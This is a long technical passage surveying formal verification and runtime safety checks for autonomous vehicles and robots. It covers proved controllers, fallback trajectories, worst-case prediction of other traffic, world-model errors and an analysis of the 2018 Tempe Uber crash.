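The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true each time around the loop. Here `d >= 0` is enough. If the robot stops, `d` doesn't change. If it drives, it had at least `T*V` metres of room and can't cover more than that before its next decision. A robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s that decides at least every 0.2 seconds must stop when it has less than 10 cm left. For models as simple as this one, KeYmaera X usually finishes the proof automatically once a person has supplied the invariant, but harder models take much more human work.

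When a test in such a program fails, the logic discards that run. Authors use tests to state their assumptions, but they can also exclude a danger this way by accident.

### Checking the controller and the model while driving

A theorem about the corridor program applies to a real robot only if the robot behaves as the program describes. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) observe in *ModelPlex* that any model deviates from the real world. Their method uses a proved model to derive tests that the vehicle's computer runs as it drives, along with a proof that the tests are correct.

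One test checks the controller, meaning whatever software made the decision. In the corridor example, the new speed passes if it is zero, or if it is between 0 and `V` and there are at least `T*V` metres of room. The software must also have reset the timer and left the distance reading unchanged. If a decision fails the test, the computer carries out the fallback, which here is to stop.

The other test checks the model by comparing successive sensor readings to see whether the robot moved as the differential equations allow. A robot that rolled down a ramp faster than `V` would fail. Real readings never match an equation exactly, so the model needs some tolerance. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer give the example of a car whose acceleration can differ from the commanded value by up to a fixed amount. If the brakes should provide 8 m/s² but could fall short by 1 m/s², the model has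 to use 7 m/s², which increases the stopping distance at 20 m/s from 25 m to 28.6 m.

The test of the model can only examine past motion. If the road is icy, the test detects the mismatch only after the car has slowed less than the model predicted, and the fallback then depends on the same tyres and ice.

Researchers disagree about what to do when the model stops fitting. Bohrer and colleagues have the vehicle brake. Fulton and Platzer describe a learning system that is restricted to proved actions while the model fits but may take any action once it doesn't. A refined version rewards the system for bringing its motion back into line with the model, and they report that in experiments this version quickly returned the system to known safe states. Braking seems the better choice for a vehicle among people, but the original proof covers neither option once the model is wrong.

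### Down to machine code

ModelPlex produces formulas about real numbers, which Bohrer and colleagues built VeriPhy to turn into machine code that a vehicle can run. VeriPhy combines the tests and the fallback into one program, replaces the real numbers with intervals that fit the processor's arithmetic, and translates the result into a language called CakeML. The CakeML compiler has been proved to produce machine code that behaves as the source program specifies. An ordinary compiler has no such proof, so a fault in it could produce machine code that lacks the properties proved about the source.

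When the intervals leave it unclear whether a decision passes, the program uses the fallback, which the researchers designed the model to always permit. Imprecise arithmetic can make the robot stop more often, but it can't make the robot accept an unsafe speed.

They tested the result on ordinary commercial robot hardware. The robot was slow compared with its braking power, so a model that lets it change speed instantly was accurate enough. A car on a motorway would need a more detailed model.

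The corridor model still assumes that at most `T` seconds pass between decisions. If the robot's computer takes longer, the robot may already have driven further than `T*V`. Other researchers start from models that represent time explicitly. *From Timed Automata to Go* describes how to generate code from timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks, and monitor that code while it runs alongside older, unverified software.

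### A safety net for ground robots

*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) applies VeriPhy to a vehicle that steers and accelerates. A planner supplies a series of waypoints, each with a speed range, and joins them with straight lines and arcs. The vehicle must stay within a set tolerance of this path and reach each waypoint at a speed within its range.

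For each acceleration, the checker tests whether the vehicle would still have room to reach the permitted speed. In a bend, it also allows for the inside edge of the path being shorter than the outside edge. With a tolerance of 1 m and a bend radius of 10 m, this increases the required distance by 21%.

The researchers proved that the vehicle keeps to these limits and that it can always reach its waypoint if it is moving forward and hasn't driven past it. The second proof rules out a design that keeps the vehicle safe by leaving it stuck. The safety proof took 279 interactions with KeYmaera X and the arrival proof took 589, while the tool filled in almost 280,000 smaller steps automatically. The theorems hold for all values of the braking and delay parameters, so nobody has to repeat this work for a similar vehicle with different brakes or delays.

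The researchers tested the safety net in AirSim, a driving simulator, with a tolerance of 1 m. Several simple steering programs and some amateur human drivers each drove three courses. The table gives the results for the slowest version of the researchers' smoother steering program.

| Course | Average speed | Controller test failed | Model test failed | Model test failed, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
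| Rectangle | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Large clover | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% | 48% |

Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violations and conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. That conclusion holds for the two slow courses, but at 29.5 m/s the simulated car's motion failed to match the model in two thirds of cases. The lack of violations on that course is therefore due more to the steering program than to the theorem.

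The safety net also doesn't check for obstacles. It keeps the vehicle on the path, so the vehicle avoids collisions only if the planner chose safe waypoints and speeds. The planner therefore stays in the trusted base unless another checker examines its path. The theorems also assume perfect sensing. When the work appeared, the researchers were still preparing to use the safety net on a physical robot.

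### A faulty rule with a valid proof

Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, proved five versions of a safety controller correct for a car that stays in its lane. Ordinary driving software requests an acceleration, and the safety controller either passes it on or brakes as hard as it can. The car must not exceed a given speed when it reaches a critical position, such as zero at a stop line. The controller judges one acceleration at a time rather than a whole trajectory, but the reasoning is much the same.

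The most cautious version assumes that the car will accelerate as hard as possible until the next decision, and checks whether it could still stop in time. A second version uses the acceleration that the driving software has requested. For a car at 20 m/s that decides every half-second, can accelerate at 3 m/s² and can brake at 8 m/s², the cautious version intervenes 39.3 m before the line. The second intervenes at 35 m if the software has requested a steady speed. Selvaraj and colleagues used KeYmaera X to prove that the second version never intervenes earlier than the cautious one, whatever the parameter values.

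However, the obvious formula for the less cautious version is wrong, because it calculates a negative speed at the end of the cycle if the car stops partway through. For example, a car is 0.3 m from the line and moving at 2 m/s, with a cycle of one second to keep the numbers simple. The driving software requests braking at 4 m/s². According to the formula, the car stops, rolls back to where it started, and then needs another 0.25 m to stop, so the checker accepts the request. The car actually needs 0.5 m to stop and crosses the line at about 1.3 m/s. The hardest braking would have stopped it in 0.25 m, before the line.

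The correct version treats a stop within the cycle as a separate case. But Selvaraj and colleagues show that one small change to the model makes the wrong formula provable. If the model requires every cycle to last exactly its full length, the car has to satisfy the rule only at the end of each cycle, so the proof misses the earlier violation. KeYmaera X then accepts a valid proof about a controller that drives over the line. *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) offers guidelines for finding such modelling errors.

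The correct proofs deliberately leave out some dangers. The model excludes any run in which the critical position first appears too close for the car to stop. If a child steps out 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the theorem doesn't apply. Selvaraj and colleagues turn assumptions like this into requirements for other parts of the car, so the component that reports the critical position must do so while there is still room to brake. The model also assumes that the car never rolls backwards, and the researchers suggest limiting the operational design domain accordingly, for example by excluding steep roads with poor grip. The five proofs are only about models, and the researchers didn't generate code from them or test them on a vehicle.

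### What stays trusted

| Work | Property proved | Level the proof reaches | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and colleagues, distance checker | No collision if both cars brake at once | Source code, given a correct code generator | Recorded traffic, on an Intel i5 |
| Rizaldi and colleagues, planner | The car avoids the obstacle and reaches the goal | Source code, given a correct code generator | One worked example |
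| Bohrer and colleagues, VeriPhy | The robot doesn't hit an obstacle ahead | Machine code | Commercial robot hardware |
| Bohrer and colleagues, safety net | The vehicle obeys its path and speed limits | Machine code | AirSim simulator |
| Selvaraj and colleagues | The car respects the critical position | Model | Not run |

Even a proof that reaches machine code relies on things nobody has proved. For VeriPhy, Bohrer and colleagues list the core programs of two proof assistants (about 12,000 well-tested lines), the translation of definitions from one assistant to the other, a small hand-written program that reads in the proofs, and the software that solves arithmetic problems. They also assume that the unverified driving software can't write to the checker's memory. If it could, it might overwrite the distance reading or the verdict.

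Researchers can reduce the risk from a faulty proof tool by checking its proofs with a second tool. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a verified program that rechecks proofs exported from KeYmaera X. A false theorem would then get through only if both tools failed on the same proof.

The processor is harder to deal with because a proof about machine code relies on a mathematical description of what each instruction does. The proof doesn't cover a chip that departs from that description because of a design fault, overheating or a stray particle that flips a bit. Engineers usually handle such faults with duplicate processors and error-correcting memory.

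A second proof tool can't catch a wrong specification, because it confirms the same theorem about the same wrong definition. People have to read the definitions and look for omissions, such as reaction time or what happens in the middle of a cycle. Some extra theorems can help. A proof that the vehicle can reach its destination shows that the rules don't leave it stuck, and a proof that the checker rejects only real collisions shows that it isn't needlessly strict. The distance checker of Rizaldi and colleagues has the second kind of proof but still accepts a one-metre gap at 108 km/h.

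## How can a check of a few seconds keep the vehicle safe afterwards?

A trajectory can be free of collisions and still lead to a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and something blocks its lane 50 m ahead. A three-second plan to hold that speed covers 45 m without a collision but ends 5 m from the obstruction. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs 18.75 m to stop, so it would hit the obstruction at about 13 m/s. The plan ends in what researchers call an inevitable collision state, from which the vehicle will crash whatever it does next.

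The following-distance rule avoids this problem behind another car, because the gap it requires includes room to stop. A check that only tests for overlaps doesn't require that room. Longer plans don't help much, since a six-second plan can also end 5 m from an obstruction, and forecasts of other traffic get less accurate the further ahead they go.

### Always keeping a way out

The solution is for the car always to hold a fallback trajectory that has already passed the check. The checker accepts a new plan only if it comes with a new fallback, and otherwise the car carries out the old one:

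```
fallback = stay parked
every cycle:
    new_fallback = a manoeuvre starting where one cycle of the plan ends
    if one cycle of the plan, then new_fallback, is safe:
        drive one cycle of the plan
        fallback = new_fallback
    else:
        carry out fallback
```

Pek and Althoff sketch a proof by induction that the car stays safe in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. The car starts at a standstill, where its fallback is to stay put. In each later cycle, it either has a new plan with a safe fallback attached or follows the old fallback, which the checker had already found safe to its end. The car therefore always has a safe way to continue, even though each check covers only a few seconds. The planner's trajectory doesn't have to be safe beyond the part the car is about to drive.

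The car in the earlier example travels at 15 m/s and needs 18.75 m to stop. With a cycle of 0.1 seconds, it covers 1.5 m in each cycle, so the checker can accept a plan to hold that speed only while at least 20.25 m of the lane ahead is clear.

| Clear road at the start of the cycle | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23.0 m | Accept | The car drives 1.5 m |
| 21.5 m | Accept | The car drives 1.5 m |
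| 20.0 m | Reject | The car brakes and stops with 1.25 m to spare |

If the checker required only the stopping distance, it would accept the same plan with 19 m clear. One cycle later the car would have 17.5 m left and would hit the obstruction at about 4 m/s even under full braking.

The limit depends on the plan. A plan that starts by braking at 3 m/s² needs about 19.5 m, so the checker would accept it if 20 m of road were clear. A planner that slows the car early enough never triggers the fallback. The limit also depends on when the check finishes. In Pek and Althoff's design, the car drives each plan one cycle after the planner produces it, so the checker has to measure the clear road from where the car will be when it starts the plan.

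The induction also holds if the planner crashes or produces nothing. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) proposes storing the latest fallback in redundant memory, so the car can still carry it out if the computer that runs the planner and the checker fails. The steering, the brakes and the software that follows the trajectory still have to work.

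The checker has to treat a late plan as a rejected one. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that returns a negative verdict if no trajectory arrives within a set time. It ran on an 800 MHz real-time processor, separate from the planner's computer. Over 800 checks, each check took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 1.2 at most. A much faster desktop processor averaged 0.17 milliseconds but took up to 1.5, so the slower chip is better for meeting a deadline. The prototype tests whether the car can physically follow a trajectory but doesn't yet test for collisions, and its fallback is unfinished, so a complete check would take longer.

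### The older form: Simplex

The Simplex architecture is based on the same reasoning. A simple controller takes over from a complex one when the system reaches the edge of a recovery region. According to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha described the architecture in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

For the car approaching an obstruction, the recovery region contains every combination of speed `v` and clear distance `d` with

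```
d >= v^2/(2*6)
```

At 15 m/s this gives 18.75 m. The switch has to happen while the car is still inside the region, and the extra 1.5 m again allows for one more cycle of driving.

Designers can calculate such a region in advance if the surroundings are simple and known. On a road, the region changes with the position and speed of every other vehicle. A trajectory checker only has to find one safe way out of the state the car is about to reach, so it doesn't need to calculate the whole region. If it misses a way out that exists, the car brakes unnecessarily but stays safe.

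Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, keep the two controllers but do the calculation while the car is driving. On a one-tenth-scale model racing car, their program computes every state the car could reach over a short period if it carried out the complex controller's latest command. If any of those states overlaps an obstacle or another car, the safety controller takes over. This works only if the period is long enough to leave the safety controller room to act. The program also assumes that the other car keeps its speed and direction, so it considers only one possible movement for that car.

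### Predicting every legal position

Pek, Althoff and their co-workers at the Technical University of Munich consider all the movements other road users could legally make. For each road user, their software starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, which allows for measurement error. It then calculates all the places the road user could occupy during each short interval of the next few seconds.

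If a car travelling at 10 m/s could brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s², its possible positions would cover 5 m of road after one second and 20 m after two, not counting the length of the car. Pek and colleagues limit this growth with traffic rules. They assume that vehicles don't reverse in a lane, don't accelerate beyond a set speed, and change lanes only into a lane going the same way. If a driver breaks one of these rules, the software stops assuming that driver will follow it. However, the automated vehicle's current fallback passed a check that assumed the rule, so it may no longer be safe.

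The software makes a similar calculation for the automated car, allowing for sensor noise, disturbances, and the difference between the planned path and the one the car follows. The combined trajectory passes if, in every time interval, the places the car could occupy share no point with the places anyone else could occupy.

Most plans would fail this test over their full length, because planners prepare for the most likely behaviour of other traffic and not for every legal behaviour. The software therefore looks for the last point on the plan from which a safe fallback is guaranteed to exist, and attaches the fallback there. As the car drives on, new measurements show what other traffic has done, and the software can usually attach a new fallback further along. This is also why the car in the example held its speed until the last possible cycle. Pek and Althoff want a safety system to intervene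 as late as possible, but intervening late also maximises the effect of any error in the estimated braking or distance when the car has to use the fallback.

### Where a fallback may end

The fallback must not end in an inevitable collision state either. Pek and Althoff require it to end in an "invariably safe set", which contains every state from which the car can avoid the predicted positions of all other road users at all later times. Calculating the whole set would take too long, so they use two smaller sets that are quick to check.

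One safe set consists of states in which the car has enough room to brake without hitting the vehicle ahead, even if that vehicle makes an emergency stop. A car following at a safe distance is already in this set, so a fallback doesn't have to bring it to a standstill. Pek and Althoff assume that other vehicles can brake at least as hard as the car, so they only need to compare where the two vehicles would stop. They also give a longer formula for cases where this assumption fails, such as when the other vehicle is a lorry with worn brakes.

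The other set consists of states with enough room to swerve into the next lane. Moving sideways by a distance `w` with sideways acceleration `a_lat`, after a steering delay `s`, takes

```
t = sqrt(2*w/a_lat) + s
```

With the values from the test car (`w` = 3.5 m, `a_lat` = 8 m/s² and `s` = 0.3 s), this comes to 1.24 seconds. At 15 m/s, the car would have to start swerving 18.5 m before a stationary obstacle. Braking at the car's limit of 4 m/s², with the same 0.3-second delay, would take 32.6 m. At 5 m/s, braking takes less distance than swerving (4.6 m versus 6.2 m). The formula doesn't include the time to straighten up in the new lane, so the software still has to calculate a complete trajectory that the car can drive.

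The planner first tests whether braking alone is enough, and tries swerving only if it isn't. To save time, it plans the forward motion and then the sideways motion, simplifying each into a convex optimisation problem. In such a problem, any solution that is the best among those near it is also the best overall, so a solver can find it quickly. If the solver finds no solution, the car carries out the previous fallback.

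Pek and colleagues test the combined trajectory again after the solver has produced it. A faulty solver can then make the car brake unnecessarily, but it can't make the car accept an unsafe fallback, so the trusted base includes the prediction and the final test but not the solver. Pek and colleagues say their prototype modules contain a few thousand lines of code. Their published proofs cover only the method, but they suggest that companies could prove the code correct too.

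### Test drives and recorded traffic

Pek and Althoff installed the system in a BMW 7 Series and carried out 127 driving experiments. They describe three of them.

In one test, researchers replaced a BMW's planner with a program that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. They placed a foam car in the lane, and the BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to it. The fallback took over after seven seconds and stopped the BMW just in front of the foam car.

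In another test, a simulated car cut in and made an emergency stop. The BMW, travelling at about 12.5 m/s, swerved onto the hard shoulder. In the remaining test, a foam pedestrian stood at the edge of the lane, and the software received simulated data showing the pedestrian walking into the road at 1.5 m/s. The BMW moved into the lane on its left, passed the pedestrian and stopped. Its sideways acceleration reached 4.8 m/s², the highest in any of the experiments. Verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three tests, on a desktop processor that the researchers had slowed to 1.2 GHz.

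The BMW remained safe in all 127 experiments, which is good evidence that a real car can follow the calculated fallbacks and that the check works with a very bad planner. It is much weaker evidence about perception and the behaviour of real road users, because the researchers simulated the moving ones.

To find out how often the system would intervene in normal traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives on a 17 km route between two BMW sites in the Munich area on the afternoon of 13 March 2019. A person drove, and they later ran the software on the recordings, treating the driver's current steering and acceleration as the plan. Predicting the other traffic took 20.1 milliseconds on average, and calculating a five-second fallback took another 16.1.

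On the drive with the most interventions, the software accepted 6,056 of 6,157 plans, or 98.4%. The researchers examined the 101 rejections by hand:

| Reason for the rejection | Number | Researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| The world model was too uncertain | 18 | Justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Justified |
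| The software didn't know who had priority | 33 | False alarm |
| The solver failed | 14 | False alarm |
| A vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | False alarm |

Over an average drive of 23 minutes, the rejections would add up to about 23 seconds. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff conclude that the system isn't overly cautious. Pek draws the same conclusion in his dissertation, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), and adds that people in a user study of adaptive cruise control felt safer and more comfortable with the safety layer.

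The rate is encouraging, but it probably makes the system look better than it is. The driver had priority on most of the route, and missing priority rules were the largest cause of false alarms, so a route with more junctions where the car had to give way could produce many more false alarms. The 18 rejections due to uncertainty count as justified because a checker has to allow for it, although some of those situations may have been harmless. If they all were, 72 of the 101 rejections were unnecessary. A recording also can't show how the drivers behind would have reacted if the BMW had braked.

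### A supervisor for a race car

Stahl and Diermeyer (2021), in *Online Verification Enabling Approval of Driving Functions*, applied the same idea to an autonomous race car, which has to drive close to others at high speed. Their published software, Trajectory Supervisor, checks two trajectories in each cycle, one for racing and one for an emergency. If it rejects either, the car follows the new emergency trajectory if that is valid, and otherwise the last valid emergency trajectory.

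The code checks the base case of the induction. According to Trajectory Supervisor's *trajectory_supervisor.supervisor module*, the program reports an error if it has no safe emergency trajectory the first time it has to choose.

If the software predicted every physically possible movement of the other cars, the predicted areas would soon become so large that overtaking would be impossible, according to Trajectory Supervisor's *SupMod Rule Reach Sets*. The software therefore uses racing rules to remove parts of these areas. For example, a driver who is partly alongside another car must leave it at least one car's width of track, so the software removes that strip from the driver's predicted area. If the car being checked still overlaps the remaining area, it could cause a collision for which it would be at fault.

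To save computing time, the software decides which rules apply now and assumes they will apply for the rest of the trajectory. Two cars that are side by side now may not be in two seconds, so the software might rule out places that the other driver can legally reach by then. Stahl and Diermeyer report that the supervisor was fast enough and effective in tests with deliberately inserted faults and on data from real runs. The software has had no certified safety validation.

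### When the worst case blocks the road

A general objection to worst-case prediction is that the car may find no plan it can prove safe, as in the overtaking problem. The predicted positions of a few cars can cover every lane within seconds. A car waiting to join a busy road might then never move, because each approaching driver could accelerate.

Pek and colleagues reply that only the short first part of the plan and its fallback have to avoid the predicted positions. This helps most at low speeds. At 15 m/s, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in 2.5 seconds, but at 30 m/s it needs 5 seconds, and doubling the time can quadruple the stretch of road that another car might occupy. The checker of Dinh and colleagues lets the car ignore distant violations, but that alone doesn't prove the car will still be able to avoid them later.

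Assuming that other drivers follow traffic rules shrinks the predicted areas further, and adding priority rules would probably have prevented many of the false alarms in Munich. But real drivers might break any of these rules. Designers therefore have to choose between a car that often hesitates and a guarantee that depends on more people obeying the rules. The recorded drives suggest that a compromise is workable in ordinary traffic where the car mostly has priority. They provide little evidence about merging, where a driver often has to rely on others to make room.

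### When stopping is the danger

A fallback that ends at a standstill can create a new hazard. On a motorway, other drivers may see a stationary car too late, and on a city street it may block an ambulance. Trajectory Supervisor accepts any standstill on the track as safe, but its *SupMod Safe End State* includes a warning that this may be wrong in a real race or on a highway. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to end in a manoeuvre it can sustain, such as circling in clear airspace.

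Braking can also cause a crash. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s², with another driver 15 m behind at the same speed. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the two cars collide with a speed difference of 9 m/s. Pek and Althoff leave following traffic out of the check unless the car is changing lanes, because the law requires drivers to keep a safe distance. This fallback therefore counts as safe in their proof, because the driver behind would be at fault.

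They also reply that a fallback rarely has to run to its end. The software keeps looking for a new plan while the car brakes, and the car resumes normal driving as soon as one passes the check. This worked well for the false alarms in the recorded traffic, which were short. It doesn't help when the lane really is blocked or the planner has failed.

If the car in the same example braked more gently, at 3 m/s², the driver behind would have enough room to react. But the car would then need 37.5 m to stop, so the checker would have to reject plans much earlier. Requiring the car to end up on the hard shoulder has a similar effect, because the manoeuvre takes longer and has to avoid larger predicted areas. A less hazardous fallback is therefore harder to find, and the car is more likely to freeze.

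## What must the world model get right?

A fallback trajectory that is safe in the world model can still end in a crash if the model leaves out a van or assumes more grip than the road provides. No car can have an exactly correct model, because no sensor measures anything exactly. It is enough for the model to be safely approximate, as Jha and colleagues ask, meaning that every trajectory that is safe in the model must also be safe on the street, though some trajectories that are safe on the street may be unsafe in the model.

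A single decision requires even less than a safely approximate model. The checker examines one plan and its fallback in each cycle, so only errors that affect those two can do harm. Suppose perception misses a car parked in a side street while the planned path goes straight on. The model isn't safely approximate, because a turn into the side street would look safe, but the plan the checker accepts is still safe. Safe approximation is useful because nobody knows in advance which trajectory the planner will propose.

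Bloomfield and Rushby use the standard vocabulary of dependable engineering, in which a fault causes an error in a system's internal state, and the error becomes a failure only if it affects what the system does. Many errors in a world model never become failures, because the next sensor reading corrects them or because they don't change the checker's answer.

### Missing objects and phantom objects

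Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list four kinds of sensing error. The system can miss an object, report one that isn't there (a "ghost"), get an object's position or speed wrong, or misread its meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light.

The checker compares the plan with each object in the world model and accepts the plan only if every comparison passes. A phantom object, which is in the model but not in the world, adds comparisons. It can hold up progress by making the checker reject a safe plan, but it can never make the checker accept a plan it would otherwise reject. A missing object removes comparisons, so the checker may accept an unsafe plan.

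In practice, phantom objects can also reduce safety. A car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind, and frequent false alarms give developers a reason to make the system slower to react, as Uber did before the crash in Tempe described below.

Errors in speed are also more dangerous in one direction than the other. In the earlier example, the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the model puts the car ahead at the same speed, and the required gap is 43.2 m. If the car ahead is actually doing 25 m/s, 29.1 m would be enough, so the checker is stricter than necessary. If it is doing 15 m/s, the car needs 54.1 m, so the checker could approve a gap that is too short.

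Such an overestimate is an unsafe model error only when it turns a rejection into an acceptance. An error of 5 m/s does this only when the gap is between 43.2 and 54.1 m. At 30 m the checker rejects the plan despite the error, and at 80 m it correctly accepts the plan.

### What the checker assumes

| Assumption | An unsafe error | An error on the safe side |
|---|---|---|
| An object exists | Perception misses a stopped van | A reflection appears as a van |
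| Its position and speed | The car ahead is slower than in the model | The car ahead is faster than in the model |
| Its class | A pedestrian appears as a post, which can't move | A post appears as a pedestrian |
| The map and the car's own position | The car has 0.5 m to spare beside it but is 0.6 m further right than it calculates | The map shows a stop line that no longer exists |
| Friction and braking | The tyres provide 3 m/s² and the model has 4 | The tyres provide 6 m/s² |
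| Delay | The car responds in 0.6 s and the model has 0.5 | The car responds in 0.4 s |
| What others may do | The driver ahead brakes at 9 m/s² and the model allows for 8 | The driver ahead never exceeds 5 m/s² |
| What is hidden from view | A car comes out from behind a building faster than the model allows | The hidden stretch of road is empty |

Better sensors help mainly with the first four rows. The last two concern things that no sensor on the car can observe in time.

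Designers have to make assumptions about traffic the car can't see. Suppose that joining a main road takes 4 seconds and a building hides everything more than 60 m away. If hidden cars never exceed 15 m/s, none can arrive before the manoeuvre is over, but a car doing 20 m/s would cover the 60 m in 3 seconds. Without an assumed maximum speed, the car could never pull out, because there could always be a hidden vehicle fast enough to reach it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore let the car assume a reasonable maximum. They also let it assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle won't step into its path. That assumption can fail even when every sensor is working perfectly, for example if a child steps out.

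### How large an error is too large?

Suppose the checker accepts a plan to follow at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 m, which is 1.8 m more than the model requires.

If the front car is really travelling at 15 m/s, it needs only 14.1 m to stop instead of 25 m, and the required gap rises to 54.1 m. In the worst case, the rear car hits it at about 8.5 m/s. If the speeds are right but the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the required gap is 62.4 m, and in the worst case the rear car hits the front car at about 10 m/s. With both errors, the required gap is 73.4 m.

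Much smaller errors are enough to make the 45-metre gap unsafe:

| Value | In the model | The gap is unsafe if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 45 m | below 43.2 m |
| Speed of the front car | 20 m/s | below 19.2 m/s |
| Braking of the rear car | 4 m/s² | below 3.88 m/s² |
| Response time | 0.5 s | above 0.55 s |
| Hardest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² | above 8.6 m/s² |

"Unsafe" here means that the rule no longer guarantees a safe outcome. A crash happens only if the front car also brakes about as hard as the rule allows for, which is rare. The table also covers each error separately. Overstating the gap by 1 m or the front car's speed by 0.5 m/s is harmless on its own, so a test of one error at a time would pass both, but together they make the gap unsafe by about 0.4 m.

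### What a margin can absorb

A checker can allow for an error of known maximum size, as the interval program of Rizaldi and colleagues does. The required gap always grows as the front car's speed falls, the response time rises or the rear car's braking weakens, so the checker only has to check the worst end of each range. If perception may overstate the gap by up to 1 m and the front car's speed by up to 1 m/s, the checker has to require a measured gap of 46.6 m instead of 43.2 m. The guarantee then holds for every error within those limits. Allowing for a speed error of up to 5 m/s would by itself raise the required gap to 54.1 m.

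Uncertainty about an object's class can't be expressed as a range of values, so if an object could be either a pedestrian or a post, the checker has to allow for every movement that either could make.

Safety margins don't protect against an object that perception hasn't detected, because they only enlarge objects already in the world model. To allow for a van missing from the model, the checker would have to treat every stretch of road as occupied.

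Engineers can allow for brief detection failures, however, if they can limit how long each one lasts. Suppose perception sometimes loses the car ahead, but never for more than 0.3 seconds. The checker can add this to its response time, which goes from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds and raises the required gap to 54.7 m. This doesn't work if perception can lose the car indefinitely, because no response time would be long enough.

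### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Software records published by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, show that radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car tracked her from then on but never correctly predicted her path.

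The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle's goal, for example, was to continue along its lane. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An object in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. The last column below adds what a perfect checker would have returned from these predictions.

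| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way | Accept |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Accept |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Accept |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | Accept |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane or standing still | Accept |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Accept |
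| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | Accept |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Accept a plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Reject |

A perfect checker would therefore have accepted unsafe plans until 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and, based on the recorded speeds, was about 22 m from where it hit her. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², so the car would have needed 26.6 m to stop. Braking immediately at that rate would have cut the impact speed from 17.4 m/s to about 8 m/s.

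The local police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. At that rate it could have stopped in 20.7 m, just short of her, but a delay of a tenth of a second in the brakes would have used up that margin. A checker with full braking as its fallback might have saved her life by slowing the car, but it couldn't have reliably prevented the collision.

The actual system did less. When it calculated that avoiding a collision would take harder braking than its limits allowed, it suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard or waited for the human operator to take over. Uber told the NTSB it added this delay because it worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The car covered about 19 of its remaining 22 m during that second. Fortune (2019) reported that the operator was watching a video on her phone.

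For the model error in Tempe, Jha and colleagues point to an object tracker that kept too little information about the world and a method of combining sensor data that did not use what the model already contained. The object was not missing from the model. The car's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

A more cautious domain model could have compensated for the changing classes. Suppose the checker had assumed that any object near the road, whatever its class, might cross at walking speed. If the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond and then slowed the car at 7 m/s², then about two seconds before the impact the checker would have rejected the plan to keep driving, and the car could have stopped in time. But the car would also slow down for bins and bushes that perception couldn't identify, which is the kind of false alarm Uber was trying to avoid.

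Uber later changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. Fortune reports Uber's claim that the new software would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber had already studied the crash in detail, but the claim is plausible because the sensors had detected her more than a second before that point.

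### Working backwards from the check

Developers usually judge perception by how often it is right, but a checker needs to know which mistakes are dangerous. For the following-distance rule, the answer takes only a little algebra. In the worst case, the rear car stops 68.2 m from its present position. The front car stops at

```
gap + v_f^2/(2*b_max)
```

and the checker accepts if this is at least 68.2 m. So the requirement on perception is that whenever the front car would really stop short of 68.2 m, the reported gap and speed must also put its stopping point short of 68.2 m.

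Suppose the true gap is 45 m and the front car is travelling at 15 m/s, so it would stop at 59.1 m. If perception reports 42 m and 20 m/s, both values are wrong, but the checker calculates a stopping point of 67 m and correctly rejects the plan. If perception reports the correct gap of 45 m with the same wrong speed, the calculated stopping point is 70 m and the checker accepts the unsafe plan, even though this report is more accurate.

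*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) automates this kind of derivation. Its example is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing, and a conventional controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

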